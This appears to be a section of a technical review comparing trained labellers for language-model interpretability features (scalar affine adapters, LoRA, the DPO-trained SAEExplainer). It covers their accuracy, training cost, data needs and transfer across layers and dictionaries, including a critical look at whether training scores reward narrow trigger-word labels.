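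In a second experiment, the researchers converted all the Goodfire labels to capital letters and trained a scalar affine adapter on them. Capitalization changes only a label's style, so it shows how far the bias controls the output. At test time, they multiplied each feature's vector by one of six scales before passing it to the adapter. Increasing the scale lets the vector outweigh the bias, which dominates at low scales.

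| Scale | Labels in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 41% |
| 2.1 | 80% | 43% |
| 3.4 | 17% | 39% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 25% |

The Goodfire feature for event listeners and callback functions shows the same progression. At scale 0.5 its label was "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE", which has the right style but is not specific. At 1.3 and 2.1 it was "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". At 5.5 the label was no longer in capitals and described a preposition, "on" or "at", instead of event handling.

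Choosing the best of the six labels for each of 1,000 held-out features gave a hit rate of 60.7%, compared with 61.8% for an adapter trained on the ordinary labels. The difference is within the margin of error. Counting only labels in capitals gave 51.1%, partly because this left fewer candidates.

The experiment shows that the bias can impose a style without damaging the meaning, and that specific meaning appears only when the vector is strong enough. It doesn't show how much of the 85% is style and how much is content, because the bias also carries some content, such as the tendency of Goodfire labels to be about an assistant. The bias is better described as preparing the model to write a feature label, so that the vector can determine which one. Because the two depend on each other, no percentage can be assigned to either alone.

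### Adapters compared with fine-tuning

Pepper and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on the same data using LoRA, which leaves the model's weight matrices unchanged and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each. At rank 4, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix needs 2 × 4,096 × 4 = 32,768 trainable parameters. The model has several weight matrices in each of its 32 layers, so the total is in the millions.

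On Goodfire features, the LoRA model had a hit rate of 62.3% and the scalar affine adapter 59.2%, each with a standard error of 0.6 points. Untrained injection reached 36.4%, so the adapter achieved almost nine tenths of LoRA's gain with a tiny fraction of the parameters. LoRA's 3-point advantage is too large to be due to chance alone, but the researchers' description of the two methods as comparable is fair as a practical judgement.

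On topic vectors, the full-rank adapter scored slightly higher than LoRA, with a recall@1 of 82.9% versus 81.6%. That adapter has 16.8 million parameters, so the result provides little evidence about small adapters.

A higher LoRA rank might widen the gap on features, although some evidence suggests that the number of trainable parameters eventually stops mattering. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a labeller trained with LoRA did about as well as a fully fine-tuned one. The LoRA version received a judge's rating of 76.0 and a simulation score of 45.6, compared with 76.2 and 45.1 for the fully fine-tuned version.

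The scalar affine adapter can't learn shortcuts, such as linking a region of activation space to a stock phrase, and the scores don't capture this advantage. A fine-tuned labeller has enough capacity to learn them, but the adapter only rescales and shifts its input, so the frozen model has to supply everything specific in the label. The model can still write a plausible label that is wrong, but it won't have learned the error from the training labels of similar features.

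### How many labels does training need?

Pepper and colleagues trained scalar affine adapters on different fractions of the Goodfire dictionary. The hit rate rose with more data, but only slightly beyond 20,000 to 30,000 labelled vectors. It levelled off in the same way on Llama Scope features, which were not in the training data.

This plateau probably reflects the size of the adapter as well as the usefulness of the labels. With so few parameters, the adapter soon has all the examples it needs to settle on a good scale and bias. Labellers with more parameters can keep improving for longer, as *SAEVerbalizer* found when it trained the later layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma on sets of increasing size. The scores are the share of labels that agreed with the reference:

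| Training labels | Training standard | Gold standard | Gold standard, start of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 3,000 | 38.4% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| 6,000 | 41.8% | 44.2% | 76.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 24,000 | 51.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The first 1,500 labels produced about 70% of the final score on both random samples. After that, each doubling of the number of labels added about 3 points on average, with no clear sign of levelling off. Features from the start of the dictionary needed far fewer labels. All the training labels had passed the strict two-stage filter, so training on 1,500 unfiltered Neuronpedia labels would almost certainly be less effective.

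A larger model helped more than extra labels. With 12,000 labels each, the best labellers built on the 1-, 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma scored 20%, 33% and 48% on the training-standard sample. Doubling the labels raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 38% and didn't improve the smallest model's. Each model has its own dictionary, and some may be easier to label than others, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

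*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* covers the widest range. With 1,024 training features per layer (0.8% of the full set), the labeller reached 71% of its final rating from the judge and 80% of its final simulation score. The paper presents this as evidence that a model needs little data to learn to explain itself. But the experiment covers 31 layers, so 0.8% is about 32,000 labels, in the range where adapters plateau.

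The percentages also look better than the scores behind them, which are a rating of about 54 and a simulation score of about 36. Copying the nearest feature's label from the full training set gives 58.5 and 33.7, so the labeller roughly matched this baseline with less than a hundredth of the labels. However, untrained injection at the best of five scales already had a simulation score of 36.4, so the first 32,000 labels did not improve that score. The remaining improvement took over a hundred times as many labels.

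These experiments use different scores and different kinds of labels, so they don't give a single threshold. For one layer of one model, a few thousand carefully filtered labels are enough to train a working labeller, and 20,000 to 50,000 give most of the performance anyone has demonstrated. Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement in their oracles' test scores within the first tenth of training, so developers can also find out early whether a training set is any good.

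### The cost of training

Pepper and colleagues train an adapter for a model of 7 to 14 billion parameters in four to six hours on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Activation oracles take longer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports about 18 hours on the same type of GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model, and Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on the faster H100. The oracles also train on about a million examples, which are more varied and generally longer than the adapter's. Training fewer parameters does little to reduce the computation per example, because each example still has to pass forwards and backwards through the whole frozen model.

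The figures for larger models are inconsistent. Pepper and colleagues give about 10 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model in their text, but their table of training times lists 9 to 15 hours on three GPUs, or 27 to 45 GPU-hours. The listed times may already be totals across the three GPUs. That would fit their estimate of 50 to 80 GPU-hours for all training in the project, since three adapters of this size would otherwise have taken at least 81 GPU-hours alone.

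The difference in cost is small. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) cites an Amazon price of $21.96 per hour for eight 40-gigabyte A100s. The 80-gigabyte version that Pepper and colleagues used usually costs somewhat more. At the 40-gigabyte price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model costs $11 to $16, and 45 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model cost about $125.

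Example-based labelling is also cheap. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline. It priced writing a million labels at $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) measured similar costs per million labels of $170 to $210 with GPT-4o mini and about $2,800 to $3,500 with GPT-4o. Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 is in the same range as the GPT-4o mini prices.

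Labels cost more when a model tests and revises them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) compares a single GPT-4o mini answer, which costs $0.0002 per feature, with an agent that makes 13 calls and costs $0.0061. It estimates a cost of up to $0.13 with the most expensive models.

### A budget for one dictionary

A researcher who wants labels for a Llama Scope dictionary of 131,000 features could label every feature from examples, or label 30,000 that way, train an adapter on those labels and use it for the rest. Training takes about five GPU-hours and costs about $14. At the speed Pepper and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B, writing a 15-token label for every feature takes less than half an hour and costs about $1.

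| Price per example-based label | Label all 131,000 | Label 30,000 and train an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0002 (one answer from a cheap model) | $26 | $21 |
| $0.0034 (one answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | $450 | $117 |
| $0.0061 (agent with a cheap model) | $800 | $198 |
| $0.13 (agent with an expensive model) | $17,000 | $3,900 |

With cheap labels, the adapter saves almost nothing on a single dictionary. It saves money if it can also label other dictionaries, or if labels are so expensive that the researcher can afford them for only a sample of features. The budget excludes the cost of finding activating examples, which both options require, although the adapter needs them for only 30,000 features. The comparison is valid only if the adapter's labels are as good as the ones they replace.

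Labels that take more work to produce may not be worth the effort in any case. The agent in the comparison above proposed up to four revisions of each first answer and ranked all the candidates on seven measures. The first answer ranked highest for 17% to 39% of features, depending on the model and layer, compared with the 20% expected if all five candidates were equally good. The agent's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from making several attempts.

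Checking labels costs far more than writing them. Testing one label for each of the 131,000 features would cost about $770 at Paulo and colleagues' price for detection scoring with a 70-billion-parameter judge. Filtering the training labels is cheaper per feature because it needs fewer texts. But most labels may fail, as most did in *SAEVerbalizer*, so a researcher might have to screen many more than the training set will contain.

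The adapters' published hit rates also depend on checking, since Pepper and colleagues test six labels per feature. If each test uses ten conversations of 40 tokens, six labels require 2,400 tokens per feature. Testing the whole dictionary would take about 57 GPU-hours, or $160, more than ten times the cost of training the adapter.

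## Can a labeller become more accurate than the labels it learned from?

In several experiments, trained labellers have written better labels than the ones they learned from. The size of the gain depends on how poor the original labels were and on which score the researchers used. Pepper and colleagues compare this to regression, where a line fitted through many noisy points can be more accurate than the points themselves.

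### Why random errors cancel and shared errors do not

Suppose someone takes 100 temperature readings while a room warms steadily, and each reading is typically off by 1 degree in a random direction. A straight line fitted to the readings is typically off by only about 0.14 degrees, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But if the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high, the line will also be 2 degrees too high, however many readings there are.

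Labels can't be averaged in this way, but the next-token loss has a similar effect. A labeller that can't memorise individual features lowers its loss by giving each wording a probability that matches how often it occurs for similar vectors. Suppose 100 similar features should all have the label "event handling in code", but only 40 do and the other 60 each have a different wrong label. The labeller would give the right wording a probability of about 40% and each wrong one about 1%, so its most likely answer would be right even though most of its training labels were wrong. If all 60 wrong labels were "code snippets", the labeller would learn to write that instead.

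Example-based labels contain both kinds of error. An explainer may see a few unrepresentative texts, and the resulting errors differ from feature to feature. But explainers also tend to write labels that are too broad, and a labeller trained on those labels will learn to do the same. *SAEVerbalizer* warns that its labels may inherit errors from its training labels and need independent checks.

The labeller also has evidence that the teacher lacked, since it receives the feature's vector and not just a sample of texts. One feature in *SAEVerbalizer* is consistently most active on the word "forever". Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained labeller wrote "forever". Another feature is most active on "lively", whether the text is about debates, music or places. Neuronpedia's label is "energetic social activities and atmospheres", and the labeller's "lively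 atmosphere" is closer but still too narrow. The researchers selected these examples, so they show that the labeller can do better but not how often it does.

### When the labeller and the teacher disagree

For *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the researchers examined 100 labels to which the judge had given the lowest rating, and looked for the source of each disagreement:

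| Source of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous or wrong teacher label | 43.5% |
| Error by the labeller | 27% |
| Feature too rarely active to describe well | 18% |
| Error by the judge | 11% |

One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label described technical terms for computational or algorithmic processes. The labeller wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", which was right but received the lowest rating because it didn't match Neuronpedia's label.

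The paper emphasises that only about 27% of the cases were genuine errors by the labeller, but it also classes the rarely active features as excusable labeller errors. Including these, the labeller was wrong in about 45% of the cases, roughly as often as the teacher label was. The paper reports that the labeller's version was better only in "some cases", so a bad teacher label doesn't imply a good new one. Because the sample contains only the worst disagreements, it can't show how many of Neuronpedia's labels are bad overall.

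The trained labeller had an average simulation score of 45.1, slightly above the 43.3 for the Neuronpedia labels it learned from (standard errors 0.7 and 0.8). For the version trained with LoRA, the lead over Neuronpedia's labels was statistically significant in a paired test. But a labeller built on the instruction-tuned Llama scored 42.7, slightly below Neuronpedia's labels. On this test, then, training on noisy labels produced labels about as good as the originals, or at most slightly better.

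### A fair comparison with the teacher

Pepper and colleagues found a larger gain. Their adapters write one candidate label at each of six injection strengths, and the teacher also gets six attempts. If the teacher's attempts are six copies of the same label, the adapter could score higher simply because its candidates differ. The teacher's original label plus five paraphrases is therefore the fairer baseline.

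In the best-known result, on Llama-3.3-70B, the adapter's labels had a hit rate of 69.7%, compared with 50.0% for the repeated teacher label and 60.4% for the label with paraphrases. Rewording the teacher's labels and choosing the best version removes about half of the adapter's 20-point lead, but the remaining 9 points are well beyond the margin of error.

The table shows the best adapter trained on labels from the same source as the test features. F1 is the detection score.

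| Test features | Score | Adapter | Teacher with paraphrases | Teacher repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Goodfire | Hit rate | 69.7% | 60.4% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Goodfire | Hit rate | 59.2% | 56.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | Hit rate | 46.1% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | Hit rate | 38.9% | 39.1% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Goodfire | F1 | 0.760 | 0.701 | 0.673 |
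| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | F1 | 0.722 | 0.712 | 0.722 |

The adapter doesn't always win. On Gemma 2 9B, it beats the repeated teacher label by 6 points but only ties with the paraphrases. On Llama-3.1-8B, it ties with the original label on detection. On the 8B Goodfire features, the paraphrases had slightly better coverage, at 89.5% compared with 87.7% for the adapter.

The 70B result is the strongest evidence that an adapter can surpass its teacher, because the adapter leads on both scores, and the two scores tend to favour different labels. The repeated teacher labels have almost the same hit rate on the 8B and 70B Goodfire features, which suggests that the adapter's lead is larger at 70B because the model is more capable, not because the teacher labels are worse. This comparison is rough because the two dictionaries contain different features.

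Six labels written independently from different example texts would be a stronger baseline than the paraphrases, because the adapter's candidates often differ in meaning and not just in wording. The same Llama model also writes the labels, writes the test conversations and judges detection, and it may be especially good at using labels in its own words. An independent judge would show how much this helps the adapter.

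### The event-handler feature

For the Goodfire feature for event handlers, number 41101, the generic teacher label has a hit rate of only 2%. Pepper and colleagues compared the labels that Llama wrote with and without an adapter, at three strengths:

| Strength | Label without an adapter | Hit rate | Label with an adapter | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a small hill or mound of earth | 0% | event listener and callback function definitions | 100% |
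| 2 | a system that detects and reports an event | 17% | code that defines a new event handler | 98% |
| 3 | a formal meeting or announcement | 3% | code that defines the event handling function | 100% |

At the middle strength, Llama without an adapter came close to the right idea, but then described a notification or an alarm. So the frozen model could already extract part of the vector's meaning, and the adapter made this reliable. Pepper and colleagues trained the adapter on other features, so its training data never paired the generic label with this vector.

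They call the example "cherry-picked but not unique". Among 4,541 held-out features from the same dictionary, they found 30 (0.7%) for which every version of the teacher label had a hit rate of zero while one of the adapter's labels had ten hits out of ten. Among 3,243 Llama Scope features, they found 87 (2.7%). Dramatic improvements therefore do happen, but we can't tell how common they are relative to dramatic failures, because the paper doesn't count the cases in which the teacher label worked every time and the adapter's never did.

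### Learning from the target model's response

A labeller that learns by imitation can average out random errors in its teacher's labels, but it can't discover a mistake that most of them share. *SAEExplainer* adds feedback that doesn't depend on the teacher, by writing texts from each proposed label and measuring whether the texts activate the feature. *SAGE* had used such tests to revise labels one feature at a time. *SAEExplainer* uses the results to train the labeller, so the labeller needs no tests when it labels new features.

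The training has five steps:

1. **Supervised start.** He and colleagues fine-tune the instruction-tuned version of the target model on Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. They use 10,000 to 40,000 features from one layer, depending on the model.
2. **Candidate labels.** The labeller writes six labels for each of 5,000 to 10,000 other features. A high sampling temperature makes the six differ.
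3. **Test texts.** A language model writes four texts of 15 to 30 words from each label. For 10,000 features, this comes to 240,000 texts.
4. **Scores.** The target model and its SAE process the texts. A label's score is the feature's highest activation anywhere in its four texts.
5. **Preference pairs.** For each feature, the label with the highest score becomes the preferred one. The rejected label is the best of those that score at least 15% lower or, if there are none, the one with the lowest score.

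They drop a feature if its best label scores below a set threshold or its six scores differ by less than 10%, because such a feature provides no clear preference.

Suppose the six labels score 12, 11, 9, 4, 0 and 0. The preferred label is the one that scores 12. The rejected label must score 10.2 or less, so it is the one that scores 9. He and colleagues describe the rejected labels as plausible explanations that fail to activate the feature, but this rule often selects one that activates it quite strongly. The labeller therefore learns to prefer stronger triggers over weaker ones, as well as real triggers over false ones.

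### How the preference pairs change the labeller

The pairs serve as training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to produce preferred answers and less likely to produce rejected ones. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

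where $x$ is the prompt with the injected vector, $y_w$ is the preferred label and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities from the labeller in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those from a frozen copy made before the round began. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A higher $\beta$ keeps the labeller closer to the frozen copy.

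At the start of a round, the labeller and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred label and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression in the large brackets becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) ≈ 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends on which label has the higher activation score, but not on how much higher it is.

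He and colleagues run two rounds. In the second, the improved labeller writes new candidates, which go through the same tests, and a copy of the labeller becomes the new reference. The second round usually reuses the features from the first. With 15,000 features to divide between the stages, using more for the supervised start and reusing the rest worked better than giving the second round new features.

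For models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, each round takes about an hour of training on one A100, plus three to four hours to build the preference pairs, which includes writing and testing the texts.

### Results against default, Claude and GPT-5 labels

He and colleagues tested the method on two layers each of Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 27B, with 300 held-out features per layer. They compared its labels with Neuronpedia's default labels, which had been the teacher, and with example-based labels from two much stronger models. For generation accuracy, a language model writes ten sentences from each label, and a sentence counts as a success if the feature exceeds half of its highest recorded activation. This is stricter than Pepper and colleagues' hit rate, which counts any activation above zero. The table gives averages over the six layers:

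| Labels | Generation accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (the teacher) | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

SAEExplainer beat its teacher on all three scores in every layer. It also beat Claude and GPT-5 on generation accuracy in every layer, but its input score was 2 points below both of theirs in one layer, and its output score was 1 to 2 points below theirs in another.

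The teacher was easy to beat, since replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude closes about three quarters of the gap in generation accuracy. SAEExplainer's advantage over the best example-based labels is more impressive, because a labeller of 8 to 27 billion parameters achieved it without being given any activating texts for the test features.

That advantage is also less certain. He and colleagues resampled the features on one Llama layer to estimate the margin of error, and report a lead over GPT-5 of 5.9 points in generation accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 9.7). But they use a GPT-5 score of 52.5% here, and their main results list 54.5% for the same layer. Using the higher score would reduce the lead to 3.9 points. The lead over GPT-5 on the output score was 6.0 points, with an interval from 0 to 12. The leads over the teacher on this layer were much larger for generation accuracy (24.5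 points) and the input score (19.0 points).

Random variation in training seems to matter little. Four labellers trained with different random seeds and samples of features had generation accuracies between 39.8% and 41.9% on the same 100 features.

### Imitation alone did not beat this teacher

An ablation tested the labeller at each stage of training. On the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first round of DPO raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5, and the second round raised both further. The final input score was 68.0%, so the labeller must have scored below 48% after supervised training, when it had only imitated the teacher. That is slightly worse than the teacher labels, which scored 49.0%, so the whole gain over the teacher on this score came from the feedback.

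This seems to conflict with the results of Pepper and colleagues, whose adapters became more accurate than the labels they learned from through imitation alone. But their adapters made six attempts per feature, and the researchers tested these and kept the best. SAEExplainer builds a similar search into training through its preference pairs. Adapters may also average out label errors better than a fine-tuned model because they have so few parameters, but no experiment has compared the two on the same features with one attempt each.

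The label for one Llama feature changed at each stage of training. After the initial supervised training, the label was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and no sentence written from it activated the feature strongly enough to count as a success. After the first round of DPO, the label was about shipbuilding and naval history, particularly "ship classes and their fates", and 80% of the sentences succeeded. After the second round, it was about shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, with details of cancellations and fates, and all of the sentences succeeded.

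The first revision corrected the label's subject from what ships are like to what happened to them. The second may have made the label more accurate or just narrower. If the feature responds equally to cancelled French ships, the mention of the Royal Navy is misleading, but sentences written from the label would never show this.

### Did the training reward the test?

Both the training score and generation accuracy measure how strongly a feature responds to texts that a language model writes from the label. He and colleagues used different prompts for the two, so that the labeller couldn't simply adapt to the wording of one prompt. Generation accuracy still isn't an independent test, because a label that is too narrow can do well on both measures.

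The training score counts only the highest activation among a label's texts, so an unreliable label can score higher in training than one with better generation accuracy. Suppose one label produces texts with activations of 12, 0, 0 and 0, and another produces texts with activations of 11, 11, 11 and 11. The first label gets the higher training score. But if success requires an activation above 6, its generation accuracy is 25%, compared with 100% for the second.

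The published examples suggest that the labeller learned to look for such triggers. For one feature, it wrote a label about film titles that include the word "Hates". The test sentence listed three such titles and produced an activation of 12.4, compared with the feature's previous recorded high of 3.0. He and colleagues take this as confirmation that the labeller has surpassed its teacher. The test does show that the label contains a powerful trigger, which GPT-5's label, about verbs ending in "-s", missed. But a sentence packed with the trigger is unlike the text in which the feature is normally active, so the test is weak evidence on whether the feature requires a film title or just the word "hates".

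The input score adds a comparison with unrelated texts but still relies on texts written from the label. The prompt for writing them specifies sentences that include the label's words and use its literal meaning, which also suits labels made up of trigger words.

The output score is the most independent of the three, since it depends on what the target model writes when the researchers amplify the feature. The training never measured this score, but SAEExplainer still beat its teacher on it by an average of 8 points. Its average lead on generation accuracy, the headline score, was 21 points.

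Optimizing the training score harder can even reduce the output score. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidates per feature from two to six and then to ten, generation accuracy rose and the output score fell at each step. They attribute this to larger pools containing more labels with extreme activations, which tend to describe only part of a feature's meaning. They chose six as a compromise.

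In a small test with people, three annotators each read labels for 50 features and chose which of two similar texts activated each feature. The activating text was a real high-activation example rather than a generated one, and the other text left the feature inactive. Guessing would give about 25 right answers. The annotators averaged 43.7 with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT's and 31.0 with the teacher's. SAEExplainer's lead over Claude is only three answers, but its lead of almost 13 over the teacher is good evidence that its labels are more useful to readers and don't just produce high activations.

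### Do different features get different labels?

McCann argues that selecting labels by detection score will favour generic ones, which are true of many features. *SAEExplainer*'s training score favours specific triggers instead, so its labels should overlap less. He and his colleagues checked this on 2,000 held-out Llama features. They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar vectors and counted how many ranked in the top 10% of all pairs for label similarity. The share was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's.

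The default labels did worse than the 10% share expected if labels had no connection to the vectors. For example, they described one feature as technical terms related to web development and another, with a dissimilar vector, as technical terms related to databases. SAEExplainer described the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code for filling and migrating databases.

The test favours labellers that work from vectors over explainers that see only texts, because the labellers receive different inputs for features with different vectors. Even wrong labels could pass if they varied with the vector. The test also covers the easy cases, whereas confusion is most likely between features with similar activity, which McCann's discrimination scoring would compare. For features with similar vectors, He and colleagues give only examples. In one, SAEExplainer distinguished a feature for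 "has" from one for "have", though it described both as being about possession or existence.

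## Does a labeller work on layers, dictionaries and kinds of concept it was not trained on?

Labellers work fairly well on other dictionaries for the same target model, and one labeller can work on all of the model's layers. They work much less well on kinds of concept they were not trained on. Adapters trained on SAE features rarely name the right topic for a topic vector, and adapters trained on topics sometimes label features worse than an untrained model does.

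In experiments so far, most held-out features came from the same dictionaries as the training features. But a labeller saves the most work on vectors that have no labels yet, such as those from a new dictionary.

### One adapter for all 32 layers

Using the smaller Llama Scope dictionaries, Pepper and colleagues trained a separate scalar affine adapter for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. They also trained a single adapter on the features from all the layers together, without any information about which layer a feature came from. The single adapter had a hit rate of 65.7%, compared with 64.7% for the separate adapters and 41.0% for untrained injection.

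These hit rates are higher than those in earlier comparisons because the test was easier. Llama wrote one conversation for each of four candidate labels, and the feature counted as a hit if any of the four activated it. If each conversation had a 30% chance of activating the feature, the hit rate would be 76%.

The single adapter scored one point higher, a statistically significant difference, but it was trained on about 32 times as many features as each separate adapter. A researcher can train one adapter for a whole model without losing accuracy.

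Pepper and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that the residual stream may represent a concept in a similar direction at every layer, so the same map works throughout. The other is that the bias vector may mainly prompt the model to write a feature label, which would help at any layer.

Full-rank adapters, like the smallest ones, can interpret vectors from multiple layers. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, full-rank adapters were trained on topic vectors from the middle half of the layers, such as layers 7 to 20 of the 28 in the smallest model. A single adapter could interpret vectors from all of these layers without being given the layer each came from.

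The fine-tuned labeller in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also worked almost as well without the layer number in its prompt, but it may have inferred the layer from the vector itself. For a separate task, the researchers trained Llama to identify where an activation came from, given the activation and the text. It named the right token and group of layers 98.7% of the time.

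The nearest-neighbour baseline gives some further evidence that layers have a lot in common. On Llama, copying the label of the most similar training feature worked better when the search covered all layers than when it covered only the test feature's own layer. On Gemma 2 9B, the two searches did about equally well, with ratings of 32.4 and 33.1.

None of these experiments tests a layer that was absent from training. The fine-tuned labeller was trained on 31 layers and tested on features from the same 31. The single Llama adapter was trained on all 32. A direct test would leave some layers out of training, for example every fourth one, and compare the adapter's labels on those layers with the labels from an adapter trained on every layer. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on two-hop questions, described below, in which an adapter trained on topic vectors from layer 19 was used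 to interpret activations from every layer.

### Are deeper features harder to label?

In *SAEVerbalizer*, agreement with the reference labels generally fell with depth. The table shows the results on the training-standard sample for labellers trained on 12,000 labels each:

| Depth of the layer | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 25% | 19.6% | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| about 50% | 18.7% | 29.4% | 39.4% |
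| about 65% | 8.9% | 21.9% | 40.3% |
| about 85% | 3.9% | 11.2% | 24.5% |

More training labels improved agreement only slightly in the deepest layers. Doubling the training labels for the deepest layer of the 27-billion-parameter model raised agreement from 24.5% to 26.7%.

Each figure comes from a separate labeller with its own dictionary, so some of the decline may reflect differences between the features. The labeller also puts deep features at a disadvantage because it injects each feature at the layer it came from. In the largest model, this leaves 45 later layers to process a vector from layer 16, but only 8 to process one from layer 53.

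SAEExplainer doesn't have this problem because it injects every vector after the second layer. He et al. tested it on Gemma 2 9B at depths of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. All three scores were highest at 30% and dipped at 50%. The input score then recovered and was above 80% at the two deepest layers, while the output score kept falling and was lowest at 90%. So the labeller could still describe what activates a deep feature, but was worse at describing the feature's effect on the output.

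The two studies use different models and scores, and the input score is lenient. Even so, the recovery at 70% and 90% suggests that much of the decline in *SAEVerbalizer* comes from injecting the vector so late.

He and colleagues suggest that features from the middle of a model are inherently harder to put into words. Their main results allow a check on this, because they include labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from activating texts. The table gives generation accuracy:

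| Target model | Layer | Depth | SAEExplainer | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 | 74% | 54.5% | 49.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10 | 22% | 53.6% | 44.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 48% | 26.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 47% | 58.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 78% | 52.3% | 49.7% |

In each model, the layer that is harder for SAEExplainer is also harder for Claude, by a similar margin. Claude never sees the vectors, so the difference probably lies in the features themselves or in the test, rather than in how well a model can interpret vectors from a given layer. Claude's similar drop also makes training data an unlikely explanation for SAEExplainer's large drop on Gemma 2 27B, although SAEExplainer had only half as many labels for supervised training at layer 22 as at layer 10.

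On Llama, however, the layer near the middle was easier than the later one, so the middle is not always the hardest part. For topic vectors, the best single layer was 63% to 73% of the way through three of the four Qwen models that Pepper and colleagues tested, and 38% of the way through the other. The best depth for one model or kind of vector may therefore not be the best for another.

### A new dictionary for the same layer

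Researchers often train several SAEs on the same layer, with different sizes or different training text. Their decoder directions all lie in the same activation space, so a labeller can take a vector from any of them without modification.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, the best labeller had trained on a dictionary of about 262,000 features from layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. The researchers then gave it features from a dictionary of about 65,000 features for the same layer:

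| Test set | Training dictionary (262,000) | New dictionary (65,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Training standard, whole dictionary | 52.3% | 64.4% |
| Gold standard, whole dictionary | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gold standard, start of dictionary | 80.5% | 56.5% |

The labeller clearly works on the new dictionary. The higher scores on the first two test sets don't mean it works better there, because each dictionary has its own test features and reference labels. For instance, a smaller dictionary may have broader features that are easier to name. The large drop for features from the start of the dictionary is harder to explain. These were by far the easiest features in the training dictionary but the hardest in the new one.

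Two further comparisons would show how well the labeller generalises. The first is with a labeller trained on the smaller dictionary, which would show whether switching dictionaries lowers accuracy. The second is with a nearest-neighbour baseline, which gives each feature the label of the most similar training feature. SAEs trained on the same activations often learn some of the same features, so a feature in the new dictionary may have a near-duplicate among the 48,000 training features. The researchers kept training and test features apart within the training dictionary, but this doesn't rule out duplicates across dictionaries.

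Pepper and colleagues made a harder switch, between Llama Scope and Goodfire's chat-based dictionary, which differ in their makers, training text and labels. The table gives hit rates for features and recall@1 for topic vectors, using the best of six candidate labels. The first column shows what each adapter trained on:

| Training data | Adapter | Llama Scope features | Goodfire features | Topics |
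|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Scalar affine | 46.1% | 52.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama Scope | With low-rank term | 44.6% | 42.1% | 0.8% |
| Goodfire | Scalar affine | 47.6% | 59.2% | 8.4% |
| Goodfire | With low-rank term | 43.6% | 55.2% | 2.8% |
| Topics | Scalar affine | 39.3% | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Topics | Full-rank | 22.1% | 32.0% | 93.7% |
| None | Untrained injection | 30.1% | 36.4% | 1.3% |

The adapter trained on Goodfire features had a slightly higher hit rate on Llama Scope features than the adapter trained on Llama Scope. The scalar affine adapter trained on Llama Scope scored 52.1% on Goodfire features, about 7 points below the one trained on Goodfire but almost 16 points above untrained injection. This was about 70% of the improvement gained by training on Goodfire itself.

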